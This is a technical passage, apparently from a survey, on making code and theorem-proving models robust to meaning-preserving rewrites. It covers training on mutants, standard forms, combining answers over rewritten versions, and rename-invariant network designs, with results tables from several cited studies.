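| Remedy | What changes | Main cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mutants | the training data | another training run | mainly the kinds of mutation used in training |
| Standard form | the input | loss of names and order | every mutation that the form undoes |
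| Combining answers | the number of versions tried | a way to pick the right answer | any rewriting, but only in part |
| Built-in invariance | the network | computation that grows with the number of names | renaming |

### Training on mutants

The simplest approach is to add a randomly mutated copy of each example to the training data. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues compared this with a stricter approach on networks that predict a method's name. They used eight mutations, including renaming, adding dead code and adding print statements (which, strictly speaking, change what a program does).

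Ordinary training looks for the settings w that give the lowest average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network is. The stricter method looks for the settings that give the lowest average loss on the worst mutant of each program:

min over w of the average of [ max over q of L(w, q(x), y) ].

The model is trained to predict a program's correct name even after the program has been mutated. Finding the worst mutant at every training step takes a lot of computation. With eight mutations, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five, so the researchers trained on one mutation at a time. They prepared the mutants in advance and left a gap for the new name or text. During training, they used the network's gradients to estimate which word would do the most harm, and filled the gap with it.

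These are the F1 scores on the original programs and on each program's worst mutant, averaged over the paper's four datasets:

| Training data | Network that reads text | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 33.3 → 19.7 | 39.4 → 22.2 |
| Originals and one random mutant each | 33.7 → 23.5 | 39.6 → 22.1 |
| Worst mutation, random new name or text | 39.1 → 30.2 | 40.0 → 25.2 |
| Worst mutation, worst new name or text | 39.1 → 33.5 | 40.4 → 28.1 |

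Adding random mutants to the training data helped the first network a little but didn't help code2seq. Training on the worst mutants helped both, and didn't lower their average scores on the original programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq gained less because one mutation can alter many of the tree paths it takes as input.

Training on single mutations also helped against five applied in a row. On one Java dataset, five mutations lowered the text-reading network's score from 32.3 to 9.8 after ordinary training, but only from 37.8 to 29.7 after the stricter training. However, the five mutations came from the same eight types used in the stricter training.

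### Whether the gains carry over

A model may learn to ignore the mutations in its training data but remain sensitive to others. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested this with six models that look for security flaws, 11 mutations and two datasets. They trained each model on one mutation at a time, then tested it on that mutation and the other ten.

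When the test used the same mutation as the training, training recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on the other. For example, if a mutation had lowered a model's accuracy from 65% to 55%, a 69% recovery would bring it back to about 62%. When the mutation was different, scores fell further after training, by an additional 30.2% and 77.5% according to the paper. A developer should therefore reserve at least one kind of mutation for testing.

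Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolProver*, applied the idea to formal proof. Language models first wrote new problems based on existing ones. A program then made equivalent versions using seven rules, including commutativity, regrouping and reordering the premises. This increased the number of statements from 57,400 to about 96,700. Each version needed its own proof, because a proof about n + 1 may not work for 1 + n. The researchers had two larger models make 50 attempts at every statement, almost five million in all, and kept 39,200 statements with proofs that Lean accepted.

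They also trained versions of their model without some of the new data. These are the shares of problems solved within 32 attempts:

| Training data | FormalMATH-Lite | miniF2F test | Inequalities | Transformed inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 44.7% | 52.1% | 43.3% | 14.9% |
| Public data and new problems | 52.0% | 68.2% | 50.4% | 33.1% |
| All of these and equivalent versions | 54.0% | 69.8% | 52.2% | 34.0% |

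The last two columns come from Ineq-Comp, which has 75 inequalities and two altered versions of each. Some altered versions are longer problems built from the same idea, such as proving f(x) + f(y) > g(x) + g(y) instead of f(x) > g(x), so they aren't all mutants in the strict sense. Of the 19-point gain on the altered versions, 18 points came from the new problems and one point, which is one or two problems out of 150, came from the equivalent versions.

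Training on the equivalent versions didn't make the final model steadier by the paper's own measure, the score on the transformed inequalities divided by the score on the originals. This ratio went from 65.6% to 65.2%. Tian and colleagues point out that it fell only because the score on the originals rose more. But then the extra data made the model slightly better at proving in general, which a larger training set might have done anyway.

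Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, had a model write the mutants itself. In the first stage of training, the model rewrites programs and earns a reward if the result compiles and gives the same outputs on a set of tests. Exact copies earn nothing. In the second stage, it practises editing code according to instructions. The researchers compared it with a model that spent the same total training time on editing alone. They then applied mutations from ReCode to a set of real editing tasks:

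| Model | Accuracy on mutants | Tasks whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, no extra training | 47.2% | 23.1% |
| QwQ-32B, trained on editing only | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| QwQ-32B, trained with SEMREP | 53.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT o4-mini | 53.7% | 16.7% |

Training the model on edits alone didn't make it steadier, but training it on rewriting more than halved the share of results that changed. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 6.7%. That figure matches the comparison with GPT o4-mini, but the gain over the model with equal training was larger.

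This is the most encouraging evidence that gains can carry over, because the test mutations came from an outside source. It isn't conclusive, since the model could have trained on similar changes, such as renaming. Some of the changes in results may also be random variation between runs. Because the reward depends on tests, the model can learn rewrites that change a program's behavior in cases the tests don't cover.

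### Rewriting the input to a standard form

A developer can convert equivalent forms to a single form before the model reads them, instead of teaching the model that they are equivalent. *Boosting the Capability of Intelligent Vulnerability Detection* (2021) notes that some tools for finding security flaws already simplify and standardize code for this reason.

A simple standard form drops identity elements, sorts the operands of commutative operations and numbers the variables in order of appearance. Here are an expression and a mutant with a new name, swapped operands, an added zero and an added factor of one. All the values are whole numbers, and single variables come before sums in the sorting:

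| Step | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `width * (width + height)` | `(height + a + 0) * a * 1` |
| Drop identity elements | `width * (width + height)` | `(height + a) * a` |
| Sort operands | `width * (height + width)` | `a * (a + height)` |
| Number the variables | `v0 * (v1 + v0)` | `v0 * (v0 + v1)` |
| Sort again | `v0 * (v0 + v1)` | `v0 * (v0 + v1)` |

The second sort is necessary because the first depended on the old names. In long expressions with many similar parts, two sorts may not be enough, and the tool may have to try several numberings and keep the one that comes first alphabetically.

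The model now receives identical text in both cases, so only random variation can make its answers differ. The method needs no retraining and very little computation. If the model's answer contains variables, the tool has to change `v0` and `v1` back to the original names.

The guarantee covers only the rules built into the form. `width * (width + height)` and `width * width + width * height` have the same value but different standard forms, because none of the steps multiplies out brackets. The steps also preserve meaning only under the same conditions as the mutations they undo. Breaking one of those conditions in a test spoils one result, but here it would give the model the wrong program every time it happened.

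The standard form also removes information. A reader of `v0 * (v0 + v1)` can't tell that it concerns a width and a height. The original order of operands may have matched the order in a formula or a comment, and a factor of one may have marked the place for a future setting. Models also rely on names when they summarize code, so a full standard form would make their summaries more consistent but worse. It is better suited to tasks where the code alone determines the answer, and to models trained on the same form. For other tasks, the tool can sort operands and drop identity elements but keep the names.

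### Combining answers over several rewritings

The opposite approach is to give the model several versions of the same problem. Suppose a model solves one version with probability s. Then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If the developer divides N attempts equally among K versions, each gets N/K attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) · (1 − s₂)^(N/K) · … · (1 − s_K)^(N/K).

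If the versions are drawn at random, the expected success rate is the average of this over all possible draws.

Suppose a model solves one version of a problem half the time and another version never. With two attempts, these are the chances of at least one success:

| How the two attempts are used | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Both on the easier version | 1 − 0.5² = 75% |
| One on each version | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 50% |
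| Both on one version drawn at random | (75% + 0%)/2 = 37.5% |
| Both on the harder version | 0% |

Spreading attempts across versions is better than making them all on one randomly chosen version. Olejniczak and colleagues prove this for any number of attempts, assuming nobody can tell in advance which version is easier. In the two-attempt case, if x is the probability of failing on a randomly drawn version, two attempts on the same version both fail with probability equal to the average of x². If the second attempt uses a new random draw, that probability is the square of the average of x. The first probability exceeds the second by the variance of x, which is never negative.

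The best choice is to make every attempt on the easier version, which is often the original because models have usually seen more problems written in that style. Combining versions can therefore lower the score as well as raise it.

To create new versions, the researchers rewrite parts of a statement using laws from Lean's mathematical library, along with simplification and commutativity rules. GPT-5.4 turns the results into properly written statements. The system then chooses the seven that look most familiar to the prover, meaning those with the lowest average negative log-likelihood, and adds the original. Each of the eight versions gets an eighth of the attempts. These are the shares of problems solved with 64 attempts, first with all of them on the original and then with the combined method:

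| Problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed inequalities | 37.3% → 45.5% | 15.3% → 17.0% |
| Original inequalities | 66.7% → 64.7% | 44.0% → 46.6% |
| ProofNet | 23.1% → 23.2% | 14.5% → 16.8% |
| miniF2F, validation half | 79.5% → 81.5% | 64.3% → 65.2% |
| miniF2F, test half | 66.8% → 67.6% | 59.0% → 57.1% |

The gain of 8.2 points on the transformed inequalities, about 12 problems out of 150, was much larger than the other gains. Those problems were altered to be awkward for provers, so rewriting them had more room to help. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did slightly worse on the original inequalities, and its score on ProofNet hardly changed. A third model, Goedel-Prover-SFT, did slightly worse on both halves of miniF2F. Results were also mixed for provers that reason first. With 32 attempts on the test half, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B improved from 71.3% to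 74.4%, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from 75.0% to 74.2%.

The method needs no retraining or extra proof attempts, but the comparison leaves out the cost of rewriting, including about one cent per problem for GPT-5.4. A developer could instead use the computation for reasoning, which takes nine or ten times as many tokens per attempt. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, eight attempts with reasoning use slightly more tokens than 64 without it. The combined method without reasoning scored higher than reasoning did on the validation half (81.5% against 78.1%) but lower on the test half (67.6% against 71.0%).

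### Choosing an answer without a proof checker

In formal proof, one success among 64 attempts is enough, because Lean rejects the other 63. Lean also prevents mistakes in the rewriting from producing a false result, though they waste attempts. To turn a proof of a rewritten statement into a proof of the original, the system puts the rewriting steps before that proof, and Lean checks the combined proof against the original statement.

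Few other tasks have such a reliable check. When a model writes code, the developer can run the candidates on tests, although a wrong program may pass. A solver or truth table can check some logical answers. For a question such as whether a function contains a bug, there is usually nothing better than a vote, which helps only if the model is right more often than not. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about five versions of a program, independently and with the same accuracy on each:

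| Accuracy on each version | At least one answer right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

The first column of results shows the success rate with a perfect checker, and the second shows the success rate with a vote. In practice the versions aren't independent, so the gain from a vote is smaller than the second column shows, even for a good model. Hort and colleagues found that none of their three ways of combining answers over mutants improved defect detection. Disagreement between versions can still be a useful warning that a person should look at the case.

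### Building the invariance into the network

A network can also be designed so that renaming can't affect its answer. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, do this by processing a separate copy of the input, called a stream, for each name. In each stream, one name becomes "this" and all the others become "other". For the formula `a and (b or c)`, the three streams are:

```
stream for a:   this  and (other or other)
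stream for b:   other and (this  or other)
stream for c:   other and (other or this)
```

The network never receives the names themselves. Exchanging `a` and `b` changes the order of the streams but not the text in them. The network applies the same weights to every stream, so it processes each one the same way wherever it comes in the list.

A single stream isn't enough, because the first one above can't tell `b` from `c`. The network therefore also averages the streams, and at each name's position it restores the information from that name's own stream. Addition is commutative, so the order of the streams doesn't affect the average. When the network writes its answer, the score for each name comes from that name's stream. If M is the network and f is a renaming, it follows that

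M(f(x)) = f(M(x)).

In other words, renaming the input renames the answer and changes nothing else.

The researchers trained small networks on two tasks. In the first, the network has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In the second, it has to produce a sequence of events that satisfies a formula in temporal logic, which also describes the order of events. A formula may have several right answers, and a program checks the ones the network gives.

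To measure consistency, they rename each formula in many ways, undo the renaming in the answers and count how many different answers remain. With P renamed versions and U different answers, the score is

1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1).

Six versions with two different answers, for example, score 80%. These are the results for networks whose training data always introduced the names in the same order, with consistency measured on formulas with five names:

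| Network | Propositional: correct | Propositional: consistency | Temporal: correct | Temporal: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.6% | 10.7% | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary, trained with renaming | 93.9% | 93.2% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| With streams | 98.0% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

The new network is perfectly consistent, as the proof requires. A model trained with renaming is nearly as consistent, especially on the temporal task. The new network's advantage is clearer when data is scarce. With a tenth of the usual training data, the new network solved 70.4% of the propositional problems, compared with 57.5% for training with renaming and 63.3% for ordinary training.

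GPT-5.2 answered 99.7% of the propositional problems correctly, but its consistency on formulas with five names was only 1.0%. This can happen because a formula can have many correct answers, and switching from one to another counts as inconsistent. For such tasks, the consistency score measures whether a model gives the same answer each time, which a user may not need.

The main limit is the computation and memory required. The work of comparing positions in the text grows in proportion to the number of names, and going from five names to ten roughly doubled the memory needed, from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes. Işık and Li tested at most ten names, whereas a large program or proof can have hundreds. Every name in the network's answer also needs a stream from the input, so the network can't introduce new names, which rules out most code writing. Like numbered variables, the design discards any meaning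 a name carries, and it doesn't address reordered operands or added zeros.

Developers can convert a trained ordinary network instead of training a new one from scratch. The researchers did this by using the stored representation of one name for "this" and that of another for "other", then training the network a little further. On formulas with up to five names, the conversion lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 90.6% on the propositional task and from 98.0% to 95.1% on the temporal one. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a large language model.

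### Making sure the model still notices real changes

A model can become steady by using less of its input, so a developer should also test it on small edits that change the right answer. Risse and Böhme collected about 26,200 C functions for this purpose. Half contain a security flaw, and the other half are the same functions after a programmer fixed the flaw.

After training on a standard dataset, all six models failed to tell flawed functions from their repaired versions, with an average accuracy below that of random guessing. They changed their answers when code was rewritten without changing its meaning, yet often gave the same answer after an edit that removed the flaw. Training that only rewards a model for giving the same answer to similar programs could make it miss more of these repairs. Including pairs with different correct answers, such as flawed and repaired functions, also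 rewards the model for detecting differences that matter.
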